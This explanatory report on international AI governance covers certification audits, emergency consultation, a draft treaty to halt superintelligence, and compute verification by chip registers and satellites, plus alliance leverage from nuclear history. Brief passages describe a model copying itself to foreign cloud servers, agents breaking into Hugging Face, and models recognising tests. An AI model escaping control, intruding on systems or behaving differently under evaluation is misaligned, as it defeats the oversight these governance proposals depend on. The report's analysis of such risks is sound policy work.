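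Tarvia passes a law that requires all this. The auditors then find that its regulator has six employees, none of whom has ever visited a data centre. They refuse the certificate, because they assess both the text of the law and whether it works. Members stop buying the Tarvian company's models and exporting chips to the data centres. They also stop buying Tarvian cars, unless the carmakers switch to models from a certified country.

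Tarvia can hire and train more inspectors. It can also ask the International AI Organization to monitor its companies as a service, while Tarvia's own courts impose any penalties. Aviation has a precedent for helping countries that fall short. After ICAO audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train officials, and the country resolved a significant safety concern.

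Whether Tarvia finds it worthwhile to comply depends on which other countries have joined. Suppose proper regulation would cost it $1 billion a year, its AI-related exports earn $4 billion a year in profit, and it could recover a quarter of any lost profit by selling elsewhere. If members buy a share *s* of those exports, exclusion costs Tarvia 0.75 × 4 × *s*, or 3*s*, billion dollars a year. Complying is cheaper when *s* is above one third.

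The scheme depends more on the size of its members' markets than on the number of members. A founding group that buys 20% of Tarvia's exports can impose a cost of only $0.6 billion, so Tarvia stays out. If more countries join and the share reaches 60%, exclusion costs $1.8 billion and Tarvia complies. Its own market then adds to the pressure on the next country. The process can also reverse. If a member that buys 30% of Tarvia's exports then leaves, the cost of exclusion falls to $0.9 billion, and Tarvia would save money by dropping its rules. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that losing a few key markets could set off a cascade of departures.

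Trager and colleagues suggest making the trade bans a condition of each member's own certificate, so that a member would have to break the rules to go on buying from Tarvia. This should make the penalties more reliable, because punishing a state that breaks an agreement usually takes a new political decision, and each government hopes that another will bear the burden. Trager and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues as evidence that treaties enforced through trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims.

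The bans would be hard to apply to software. A customs officer can tell where a car comes from, but not which AI model helped design its gearbox. The scheme also covers only civilian AI, so a government could avoid the audit by putting a project under its defence ministry.

A more serious weakness is that the scheme puts the most pressure on countries like Tarvia and the least on the two that matter most. If the auditors found that US oversight was inadequate, members would have to stop using most of the world's best models. Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could in principle withhold hardware, but they depend on the United States for their security. Everyone would have a strong incentive to find that US oversight was good enough.

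International auditors would have trouble finding out whether leading AI developers were following the rules. Trager and colleagues would leave the inspection of these developers to their home governments, because foreign inspectors might learn how to copy the models. International inspectors would therefore visit companies in small states that asked for them, while the United States and China would inspect their own. Hans Blix, when he ran the IAEA, compared his agency's work to the regular inspection of a lift, and said a sign might be less credible if it showed that the owner had done the inspection. Auditing the national regulators gives some protection against this problem, but the auditors would still not inspect the leading developers directly.

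### Consulting in an emergency

A certification audit could take months, but a government may have only hours to respond when an AI system is spreading through other countries' networks. Mengesha argues that companies' safety policies focus on preventing failures and neglect what happens when prevention fails. Even when prevention is very good, small risks add up across many systems. If each of 100 powerful systems independently has a 1% chance of a serious failure, the chance of at least one such failure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

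Governments could agree to consult one another during an accident, or earlier, when tests show that a model has reached a *capability threshold*, the level of ability that triggers stricter rules or consultations. Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* proposes a body that would link national AI safety authorities and ensure that states adopt such "tripwires" and model registration. The closest existing system is the International Health Regulations, which require states to report certain outbreaks within a fixed time. In return, states learn about outbreaks elsewhere.

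Mengesha proposes that participants plan their responses in advance. A public authority would keep a library of scenarios, and developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file "if-then" plans listing the triggers for action, what they would do and the resources they had set aside. They could also post bonds, which they would lose if a trigger occurred and they did nothing.

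In one possible scenario, a model copies itself to a cloud company's servers abroad. The developer plans to ask the cloud company to shut the servers down, but the company plans to wait for an order from its government. That government plans to wait for a formal request from the developer's government, which has no plan. Each position looks reasonable on its own, but together they leave the model running. The authority could find this problem by reviewing the plans beforehand, which is far better than discovering it during the emergency.

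Mengesha supports the idea with experiments in which players must together contribute enough money to avoid a disaster. When the players don't know exactly how much is enough, contributions collapse, even among people who want to cooperate. Actors would learn from filed plans what the others intend to do, but not where the danger begins. So the experiments are at least as strong an argument for better science as for a registry of plans.

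If-then plans can also weaken safeguards. Mengesha notes that Anthropic's approach allows it to lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. If every developer had such a plan, one careless company could lower the standard for all of them.

Consultation at a capability threshold has a further problem that health officials don't face. An outbreak doesn't benefit the country that has it, but a government whose company has just built an unusually powerful model has gained an advantage over its rivals. It therefore has a motive to hide the test result or call it inconclusive. A promise to consult is more credible if someone outside the country can also see the result.

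### Joint research and shared benefits

Joint research requires states to contribute money, scientists and access to models. Ho and colleagues describe an AI Safety Project modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and ITER, the international fusion project. It would bring leading researchers together and give them enough computing power to study how to make advanced systems reliable and hard to misuse. The argument for joint funding is that everyone benefits from safety research, so each company and country is tempted to leave it to others.

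CERN, however, owns the machines its physicists use. A safety project would have to rely on companies for access to AI models, and the companies would worry that visiting researchers might copy a model or learn how to rebuild it. Governments can obstruct access too. In October 2026 the Trump administration lifted a block that had kept American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models, CNA reported. Some research needs less access. Scientists can develop tests by querying a model through an ordinary connection, and they can study the inner workings of an older model whose weights are less sensitive. Ho and colleagues also worry that the project would draw scarce safety researchers away from AI companies, and suggest joint appointments as a remedy.

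Countries with frontier AI systems would share the benefits by giving other countries access to them. One precedent is Gavi, a partnership that funds new vaccines and negotiates bulk contracts for poorer countries. A similar body could buy access to AI models, adapt them to languages and needs that companies neglect, and offer them to states that accept safety rules. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes "Chips for Peace", a 2024 plan by O'Keefe that combines this reward with a penalty. Member states would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits widely, and together restrict the supply of chips to states that stayed out.

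Shared access could improve security directly, because a small country could use a model like Claude Mythos to find flaws in its own systems before attackers did. But attackers could use the same access. The IAEA's fuel bank avoids this problem by holding uranium that suits power stations and not bombs, but nobody has found a reliable way to make a general-purpose model that can repair software but not break into it. The institution could keep the model's weights to itself and watch for misuse, though some governments would not want foreigners reading their requests. Ho and colleagues also point out that access does little for a country without the infrastructure and trained people to use it.

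### Control of development itself

The most demanding proposals would require states to give up the right to build frontier AI on their own. An international laboratory might do all of this work, or an international authority might license every large training run. A draft treaty would go further and halt development. The precedent is the Baruch Plan, which the United States proposed to the United Nations after the Second World War. It would have given an international organisation control of the raw materials for nuclear weapons and a monopoly on all dangerous nuclear activities.

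The argument for central control is that rules about sales and release may come too late. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were in training and testing, not on sale. Central control would also remove the option of racing alone, which makes caution so hard for two rival states. But members would be trusting a single organisation with a technology of great economic and military value, and would have no competing laboratory to turn to if the organisation was slow or badly run.

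Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and found that nuclear models appear dominant in proposals about catastrophic risk. Hatz's evidence includes Maas and Villalobos's 2023 review of proposed institutions. Critics object that AI has uses throughout the economy, is hard to detect and comes mainly from private companies. Hatz answers that a comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, because learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI is useful too.

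The Baruch Plan may offer a lesson for AI agreements. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not consider an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. China could raise the same objection to a freeze today, when the United States has about five times China's share of the computing power in leading AI supercomputers.

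Inspection by an international agency would be a more limited form of control, but the IAEA is a weaker precedent than it looks. Trager and colleagues point out that the IAEA checks the declarations of states without nuclear weapons under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. An AI agency would have to inspect the equivalent of nuclear-armed states.

### Membership, votes, secrets, money and speed

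Any new body must decide who can join. A few allied states can agree quickly and will share more information. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could start one and use trade to draw in the rest. But Ho and colleagues warn that states left out at the start may be harder to enlist later. One compromise is a basic set of rules for everyone and a stricter set for a smaller group.

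Voting rules have to keep powerful states involved without making other states feel they have no influence. If each state had one vote, the many countries without frontier developers could outvote the United States and China, which would probably refuse to join. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten members that the previous board considers most advanced in nuclear technology, so influence shifts as technology spreads. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber, gives equal voting power to environmental, social and economic chambers. An AI body could require a majority of frontier states and a majority of the others. With only two frontier states, each would have a veto, because a majority would require both.

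Secrecy can undermine even simple standards. Suppose a company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the usual compute. The compute threshold should then fall tenfold, but explaining why would reveal that the discovery exists. The company's government could recommend the new threshold without giving a reason, but rivals might suspect it of trying to slow them down. When the IAEA began using intelligence from member states after the Gulf War, it had staff sign confidentiality agreements, limited how many people saw the material and allowed private briefings of its director general. Trager and colleagues think similar measures would help with AI but would not persuade leading states to share everything.

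Funding can also compromise an international institution. An agency that depends on voluntary contributions has reason to avoid offending its largest donor, and one that depends on company fees has reason to treat those companies leniently. Fixed contributions from members would be safer. A permanent secretariat independent of the members seems to make international organisations more credible and effective.

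Broad membership, careful voting and protection of secrets all slow an institution down. Trager and colleagues recommended in 2023 that governments agree on the structure of the organisation they proposed within six months of a summit, but three years later no such organisation exists. A body without a treaty can start sooner. ICANN, the private non-profit that manages internet domain names, was set up without one and works well, although states that want more influence over it often question its legitimacy. A treaty body could save time if governments agreed on broad aims and let technical staff update the details.

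### One body or several

Supporters of a central institution see today's summits, panels and networks as part of the problem. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) calls for a system centred on the United Nations, arguing that fragmented rules obstruct cooperation and that no country can escape risks that cross borders. It also points to China's proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization. The Conference is based in China, which is not a member of the network of AI security institutes and would have more influence in a body open to all countries, but this doesn't make the argument wrong.

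A single body would be easier for small countries, because a ministry with three AI specialists cannot follow seven institutions. It would also allow bargains across subjects. A state that disliked inspections might accept them in exchange for access to advanced models, and that deal is simpler when the same members decide on both.

One argument for having several bodies is that it limits the damage from a design mistake. If a single institution had every function, the United States or China could stop all the work by blocking it. Today the United States can vote against the UN panel and still work with the institute network. Different jobs also suit different organisations, since a scientific panel should publish what it learns, while an inspection agency has to keep much of what it learns secret. In aviation, ICAO sets minimum standards and audits states, while national regulators, regional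 bodies and industry associations do most of the safety work.

Aviation regulators in many countries share a single set of audit results from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), and AI bodies could share results in the same way. Several teams can continue to do research and testing, and several registries can collect incident reports if they use the same format and share what they receive. Only one body should issue certificates, because if two did, applicants would go to the more lenient one.

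## How compliance could be checked and what happens when a state leaves

A state that gives up something valuable under an AI agreement will want evidence that its rivals have given it up too. Checking that the other parties are keeping an agreement is called *verification*. For AI, states could count chips, look for data centres, examine training runs, question researchers or test finished systems. A promise to report accidents needs fairly few of these checks, while a ban on training more capable models needs nearly all of them. One research group has written out such a ban in full.

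### A draft treaty to stop superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to halt progress towards AI that is substantially smarter than people at every mental task. Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, think developers are not on track to make such a system safe. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will to sign, but the draft is specific enough to test.

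Any state could join, but at first only the United States and China would sit on the Executive Council. The council would act by consensus, so each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would keep registers, coordinate inspections and propose changes to the limits.

The draft would ban any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ operations (FLOP). For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to show its code and data to the technical body, and could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved in writing. Smaller runs would need no permission. The ban is strict enough that it would have ruled out the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and by mid-2025 developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. People could keep using those models, but could not put more than 10²³ FLOP into further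 training.

The draft would also require any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared, monitored facility. Owners would keep their chips and could still run existing models on them. States would have 120 days to register these clusters, and factories that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

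Finally, the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, allow training across scattered sites, or improve AI chips. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis could continue.

### How long an unmonitored cluster would need

The 16-chip limit is meant to make cheating slow. An H100 can perform 989 trillion operations a second in a 16-bit number format, and about twice as many in a less precise 8-bit format. Scher and colleagues assume that a cheat would use the 8-bit format and reach half its theoretical speed, or about 989 trillion operations a second.

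16 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.58 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second

10²⁴ ÷ (1.58 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 6.3 × 10⁷ seconds ≈ 731 days

The largest legal unmonitored cluster would therefore need two years to reach the training limit. It would reach the 10²² threshold for monitoring in about a week.

But the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, by about threefold a year according to an estimate the draft cites. If that continued, the time needed to match a model trained at today's limit would fall from 731 days now to about 244 days after one year and 81 days after two.

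| Years of progress | FLOP needed to match a 10²⁴ model of today | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 731 days |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 244 days |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 81 days |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 27 days |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 9 days |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 3 days |

Soon after the fourth year, the run would need less than 10²² FLOP, and nobody would have to report it. To preserve the two-year delay, the technical body would have to cut the permitted cluster from 16 chips to about five after one year and to less than one after three. A single invention could also shorten the delay suddenly. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most modern language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold. Another advance of that size would reduce the delay from 731 days to about 100.

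Scher and colleagues cite the research ban in response to this objection. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea, but without the ban governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. The head of the technical body could also tighten the limits immediately for 30 days, after which the council would have to approve the change.

The reply follows from their premises, but it means that inspectors have to control ideas as well as chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half of those innovations could be developed with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. A small team could therefore legally own enough unmonitored hardware to do research that the treaty forbids. The team might not get far, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail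 in large ones, and a large test would be easier to notice.

### Finding chips and data centres

A *chip register* records who owns each AI chip and where it is. Inspectors can compare it with manufacturers' sales records to catch owners who declare fewer chips than they bought. They would miss smuggled chips, and Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. A register also shows rivals how much computing power a company or army has. Manufacturers already have the sales records, but there is no international register today.

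Public data on AI chips has large gaps. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that researchers have traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Researchers have matched only 15% of the chips to particular large facilities.

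Export controls offer a chance to practise checking compliance. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes remote video inspections of data centres, which are relatively established, and a new method in which customers receive short-notice requests to return chips. A customer who had secretly resold the chips could not return them. Both methods are fairly invasive, and neither stops a violation by itself.

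Satellites can find large data centres without the host's permission, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers, which are unusual for a building of only 2,000 square metres. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which software that sorts satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed every smaller one. At a site with 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

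Electricity records help if the utility shares them, but cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also use a lot of power around the clock. Both methods are ready for use on large sites. They reveal little about the work inside, so they cannot distinguish a banned training run from a permitted service.

Setting the draft's training times beside these findings shows the problem.

| H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Detection from outside if nobody hides the site |
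|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Reliable |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Mostly reliable |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Much harder |
| 100 | 117 days | Looks like an ordinary building |
| 16 | 2 years | No distinctive sign |

A secret cluster of 1,000 chips could reach the limit in less than two weeks, and satellites might well miss it. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out that a state could hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think the upper end would be difficult to conceal. They conclude that verification depends on finding hidden chips, because otherwise inspectors monitor only the chips that states choose to show them. Their estimate comes from public research, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than it suggests.

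Scher and colleagues reply that a secret project also needs suppliers, builders and engineers, any of whom may leave evidence or reveal the project. If there is credible evidence, a *challenge inspection* would give inspectors access to a suspected site within 24 hours. Each country could receive up to 20 of these inspections a year.

A serious flaw in the draft is that the Executive Council has to approve each challenge inspection by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. This makes the check weakest on the two states most able to run a secret project. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member has no right to refuse a challenge inspection, although no member has ever demanded one.

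### Checking what known computers are doing

Once a data centre is on the register, inspectors can visit it, count the chips and see whether they are running. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors could also learn trade or military secrets. Cameras and seals can cover the time between visits, as they do at nuclear sites, where the IAEA has more than 1,400 cameras. But cameras do not show which program the chips are running. The most thorough proposed audits, which would take some hardware apart and continuously look for deception, are not yet feasible.

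To check which programs a data centre runs, inspectors could monitor the cable connecting it to the outside world. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the time and a *hash* of all the traffic, which is a short code that changes if the data change. The operator would later have to show that its declared work matches those codes, and inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared jobs. The scheme is still a research proposal. It might catch an operator who claims to be serving customers while training a new model, but it would not reveal a second, undeclared data centre.

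Training also needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables, which would let a data centre run models for customers but make large-scale training impractical. New training methods that need less communication between chips would weaken this check, which is one reason the draft restricts research on them.

Devices on chips could report the chips' location, limit what they do or switch them off if the owner lacks a licence. This would reduce the need for foreign inspectors. But existing chips lack such tracking, owners can refuse software updates, and a capable state might break the protections. A remote off switch would also be an attractive target for an enemy. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that devices able to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop, though weaker versions could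 be ready in months. Until the devices are ready, Scher and colleagues want inspectors on site and would require chips to be turned off if nobody can verify their use.

Inspectors can also test finished models for unexplained jumps in ability, which would suggest secret training or research. But a secret project would not give them access to its model, and some models can recognise a test. Scher therefore treats a suspicious score as a reason to investigate, not as proof. Software could screen users' questions and a model's answers for signs of banned research. AI companies already screen for other kinds of misuse, but it would be difficult to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening covers every chip. Screening could also expose users' private conversations.

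### Questioning the people involved

A researcher with a new training method may leave no trace visible by satellite. Scher lists 28 ways to check compliance with research limits, and rates whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work as probably the best for finding secret projects. Perhaps tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is few enough for governments to track many of them.

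Whistleblowing could start immediately at little cost. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft would add asylum for whistleblowers and their families. An informant could reveal a site that every other method had missed, but a small, loyal team might not produce an informant. Informants might also disclose military secrets unrelated to AI.

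Interviews are also ready to use. Chemical weapons inspectors already have the right to question staff at the sites they visit. Under the draft, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and each researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent misconduct. Supervision would protect researchers from foreign pressure but make it harder for them to speak freely about a government project. Interviewers might also pick up commercially valuable ideas.

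For known AI companies, Scher suggests resident auditors, like the inspectors stationed at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI tools could read the company's code and report only suspected violations, which would protect its other secrets. Those tools would have to resist manipulation, and the auditors would have to know that they had seen all the code.

National intelligence agencies can intercept messages, follow payments and recruit agents without the consent of the state they are monitoring. They have long looked for secret weapons programmes, but they can fail, as the Soviet Union's hidden biological weapons programme showed. They may also be unable to convince other governments of what they find without exposing their sources.

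These methods lose value if AI takes over AI research. A secret project would then need chips but hardly any people, so there would be fewer potential informants. This is a good reason to agree on verification before that happens.

Critics of such a treaty can reasonably object to the surveillance, which Scher warns governments could misuse for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Scher and colleagues argue that careful limits can reduce this danger, and that an uncontrolled race might give a handful of people far greater power. Their argument will persuade only those who think superintelligence may be close, because anyone who thinks it is distant would see the surveillance as a serious risk with little benefit.

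The draft allows for fewer foreign visitors and more automated checks at sensitive military and intelligence sites. Governments would find this easier to accept, but it creates another gap, because a state would probably choose such a site for a secret project.

### When an agreement should end

The draft's limits on training are meant to buy time until people can build superintelligence safely, rather than to prevent it permanently. The limits have no end date, but Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once safety research has a strong record of success and experts agree that its methods work.

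*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines two conditions that an agreement could include. A *relaxation condition* raises the compute limit once a specified event occurs, while a *termination condition* ends the agreement. Finke surveyed arms control and environmental treaties and found none that would end once a specified goal was achieved. They mainly set out how a dissatisfied state may leave.

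Finke judges possible conditions for lifting a ban by how accurately they track the danger, how easily states can verify them, how much freedom they leave to governments, and whether they have worked before. These aims conflict. A fixed date is easy to verify, but its arrival wouldn't show that AI was safe, and companies could prepare to resume at full speed. A panel of experts could assess the danger better, but governments would hesitate to join if the panel could overrule them. A period without AI accidents would show at most that existing systems are safe, and someone who wanted to keep the ban could stage an accident.

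Finke suggests imposing the limits at once for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing them. The conditions would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI that escapes human control. If the parties had not agreed on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it.

A state could also withdraw on four months' notice after an "extraordinary event". Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement starting to build a data centre large enough to compete. The fastest such project took about four months, so a member that gave notice when construction began would be free of the limits by the time the rival site opened.

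Leaving the November 2025 draft would be much harder. A state would have to give 12 months' notice and then hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it later tried to build superintelligence, the remaining members could respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes.

The two plans also treat deadlock differently. Under Finke's plan, the limits lapse if the parties cannot agree to continue them, so a state that wants to race can reject every proposed condition and wait. Under the draft, the limits stay until the United States and China both agree to lift them, so either could prolong them indefinitely. Whether a government would sign depends partly on whether it is more afraid of the limits lapsing or of being unable to end them.

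It also depends on how far ahead or behind the government expects to be when the agreement ends. Finke assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A freeze could let China catch up, and Scher and colleagues accept that their plan gives up the American lead. China would worry about hardware, because if the United States still had five times as much computing power when the limits ended, it could finish the same training run in a fifth of the time. An agreement could narrow that gap by limiting chip production, which the draft allows, but the United States would then give up a second advantage.

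Finke argues that governments are more willing to join an agreement if they can leave, because their view of AI's risks and benefits may change quickly. A state that feels trapped is also more likely to cheat. But an easy exit makes each state's promise less valuable to the others. A state that left with 10,000 H100s could train a model at the agreement's limit in little more than a day.

Taking away a departing state's chips would work only if that state cooperated. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and sanctions did not stop its weapons programme. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, when it decided the limits on missile defence no longer suited it. Neither the United States nor China would be likely to surrender data centres it considered necessary for its security, and bombing them could start a war between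 nuclear powers. The draft's exit rules are therefore more credible against a smaller state than against the United States or China, its two leading members.

### What allies could add

The United States could not track new chips without Taiwan's TSMC, the Dutch firm ASML and South Korea's memory makers. TSMC also dominates the packaging that joins processors to their memory. Besides the South Korean firms, only the American firm Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes it feasible to follow every new AI chip from factory to data centre, or to halt production if tracking fails.

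The same governments could discourage states from leaving by blocking sales of AI chips to any that did. A departing state could keep the chips it had, but these typically last only a few years, and it would struggle to replace them if every major supplier refused to sell. The pressure would build slowly and would be weaker against China, which has its own growing chip industry. It would not affect chips that are already hidden.

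Taiwan would need a special arrangement, because most governments do not recognise it as a state. It does not count as a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty today, but it says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles, and it allows IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest following this precedent for AI.

Allies could also contribute intelligence by sharing satellite images, tracing payments, interviewing engineers who had worked abroad and sheltering whistleblowers. They could open their own electricity records and data centres to inspectors. Evidence from an American ally would convince the United States more easily than China, which might suspect a political motive. The draft partly deals with this by giving both countries everything the technical body collects and letting each do its own checking.

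The allies would have no vote on the original Executive Council. But the draft allows the council to add states with particular leverage over AI development, and the Netherlands or South Korea could ask for a seat in return for opening its factories to inspectors.

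## How an alliance helps or hinders a state that wants others to follow

Tracking AI chips could cost Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean companies some sales, but their governments might still agree to it because they depend on the United States for their security. In *Collaborating with allies to shape the trajectory of artificial intelligence*, a memo from shortly after the United States joined the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, Imbrie and Fedasiuk called American alliances a "proven asset" for setting global norms on AI. They cited a survey of more than a dozen allies and partners, in which 80% of officials said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. Those answers are old, and a government can consider its ally reliable without being willing to do what the ally asks.

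The history of nuclear weapons provides better evidence. For decades the United States promised to defend other countries while trying to stop them from building their own bombs, and historians can now read records of many of the private conversations.

### What a leading state can use

Sharing intelligence and expertise is the gentlest way to get other states to follow. Few governments can test a frontier model, so a state with a strong testing institute can change what others believe about the danger, and they may then decide that acting is in their own interest. Close allies already have secure channels for exchanging secrets. But this won't be enough for a government that already understands the risk and prefers the revenue.

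A leader can also offer a *security guarantee* (a promise to defend another state if someone attacks it), access to its technology and markets, or money. In *Atomic Assurance*, Lanoszka (2018) describes how South Korea sent troops, about 50,000 at one point, to fight beside the Americans in Vietnam. In return it received much more American economic and military aid, and assurances about its own defence.

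A leader can threaten to take away anything it gives. *Achieving Burden-Sharing* (Blankenship 2025) compares two ways of getting allies to spend more on defence. Under *conditionality*, the United States threatens to abandon an ally unless it spends more. Under *retrenchment*, it cuts back the help it will provide in a war, for example by bringing troops home. Only conditionality lets the ally keep its protection by changing its policy.

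The leading state's own conduct also affects whether allies follow. If the United States licensed its frontier developers, an ally could license its own without giving American competitors an advantage. If it asked allies for restraint that it did not impose at home, their companies would have a good argument against complying.

### Why others might follow

Political scientists call a state that is strong enough to make and enforce rules for others a *hegemon*. In *After Hegemony* (1984), Robert Keohane argued that international cooperation could survive the decline of American economic dominance, because states keep institutions that are useful to them. An institution makes new agreements easier to negotiate and lets members see who is keeping their promises, so each has a reputation to protect. A hegemon makes institutions easier to build, but they can continue without one. If Keohane is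 right, AI rules could outlast US interest in them once they are established.

G. John Ikenberry argued in *After Victory* (2001) that a leading state can win lasting consent from weaker states by binding itself to institutions that limit its power and give them a say. The United States did this after 1945 through NATO and the new economic institutions. Weaker states accepted its leadership partly because these commitments made it harder for the United States to dominate or abandon them.

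Glenn Snyder's *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984) describes two fears that remain even between close allies: *abandonment*, when a partner fails to help, and *entrapment*, when a partner drags its ally into a conflict the ally does not want. A closer alliance makes abandonment less likely and entrapment more likely, though scholars disagree about how often entrapment happens. An ally that fears abandonment may accept American AI rules it dislikes. Fear of entrapment may lead an ally to refuse even rules it likes, because joining could bring Chinese retaliation.

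Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman put less weight on consent. In *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), they pointed out that money and data pass through networks with a few central hubs. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off. In 2012, for example, American and European pressure led SWIFT, the Belgium-based messaging system that banks use for international payments, to disconnect Iranian banks without Iran's consent.

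US allies host several of the hubs for AI hardware, so they share this kind of power and have leverage over Washington. Frequent use of this power also encourages everyone else to build alternatives to the hubs.

### When compliance is worth the cost

A simple calculation shows why a valuable alliance may still bring little influence. It is an invented illustration, not a model taken from these writers. Let *B* be the value to an ally of what the leader provides, and *C* the cost to the ally of doing what the leader asks. The ally thinks it has a chance *p* of receiving *B* if it complies and a chance *q* if it refuses. Complying is worth *pB* − *C* and refusing is worth *qB*, so the ally complies if:

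(*p* − *q*) × *B* ≥ *C*

Suppose *B* is 100 and *C* is 20.

| The leader | *p* | *q* | (*p* − *q*) × *B* | The ally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is reliable and rewards compliance | 0.9 | 0.5 | 40 | Complies |
| Is unreliable | 0.6 | 0.5 | 10 | Refuses |
| Gives an unconditional guarantee | 0.9 | 0.85 | 5 | Refuses |

The alliance is worth the same in every row. The ally of the unreliable leader refuses because it might lose its protection even if it complies. The ally with an unconditional guarantee refuses because it expects protection anyway, and it would comply only if *B* rose to 400. When Washington's European allies voted for the UN's AI panel despite American opposition, *p* and *q* were probably almost equal.

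Retrenchment lowers both *p* and *q*, whereas a conditional threat lowers only *q*, as long as the ally believes that complying will protect it. A leader that keeps changing its demands after an ally has met them lowers *p* as well. Ikenberry's self-binding raises *p* but also *q*, because a leader that cannot easily desert its allies cannot easily punish them either. Payments reduce *C*, and shared intelligence can too if it convinces the ally that the rule is in its own interest. If *C* falls below zero, the ally would adopt the rule without any leader.

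Nuclear weapons are a more complicated case because a bomb partly replaces American protection. When an ally loses confidence in the United States, *p* falls, and *C* rises because the bomb becomes more valuable. Most AI safety rules don't have this effect, since a country that refuses to test its models does not gain a substitute for American troops. But a country that the United States asked to stop building its own frontier AI might see that project as insurance against American unreliability, much as some allies saw the bomb.

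### West Germany

Few allies have had a stronger US security guarantee than West Germany. Miller (2016), in *Article Review 50*, notes that the United States stationed nuclear weapons and hundreds of thousands of troops there, and gave West German forces physical access to some of the weapons. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer still doubted that this protection would last. In the autumn of 1956, after American newspapers reported plans for large troop cuts in Europe, he wrote that American troops would almost certainly leave Germany within four years. His government soon joined France and Italy in a short-lived project to develop nuclear weapons.

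Gerzhoy argues in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint* that a protector may have to threaten an ally with abandonment to stop it from acquiring nuclear weapons. Miller explains that the theory also requires an assurance that protection will continue if the ally complies, and predicts that the threat will work best on allies that depend heavily on the protector's military. In the inequality, the threat lowers *q* while the assurance keeps *p* high. Gerzhoy thinks insecure allies can never fully trust a guarantee, however generous. This would explain why 12 of 27 American clients explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

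The most direct evidence of a threat comes from February 1968, when Walt Rostow, the US national security adviser, spoke to Rainer Barzel, who led the chancellor's party group in parliament. Rostow warned that West Germany would "tear apart the Alliance" and might be destroyed if it refused to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and built its own nuclear weapons.

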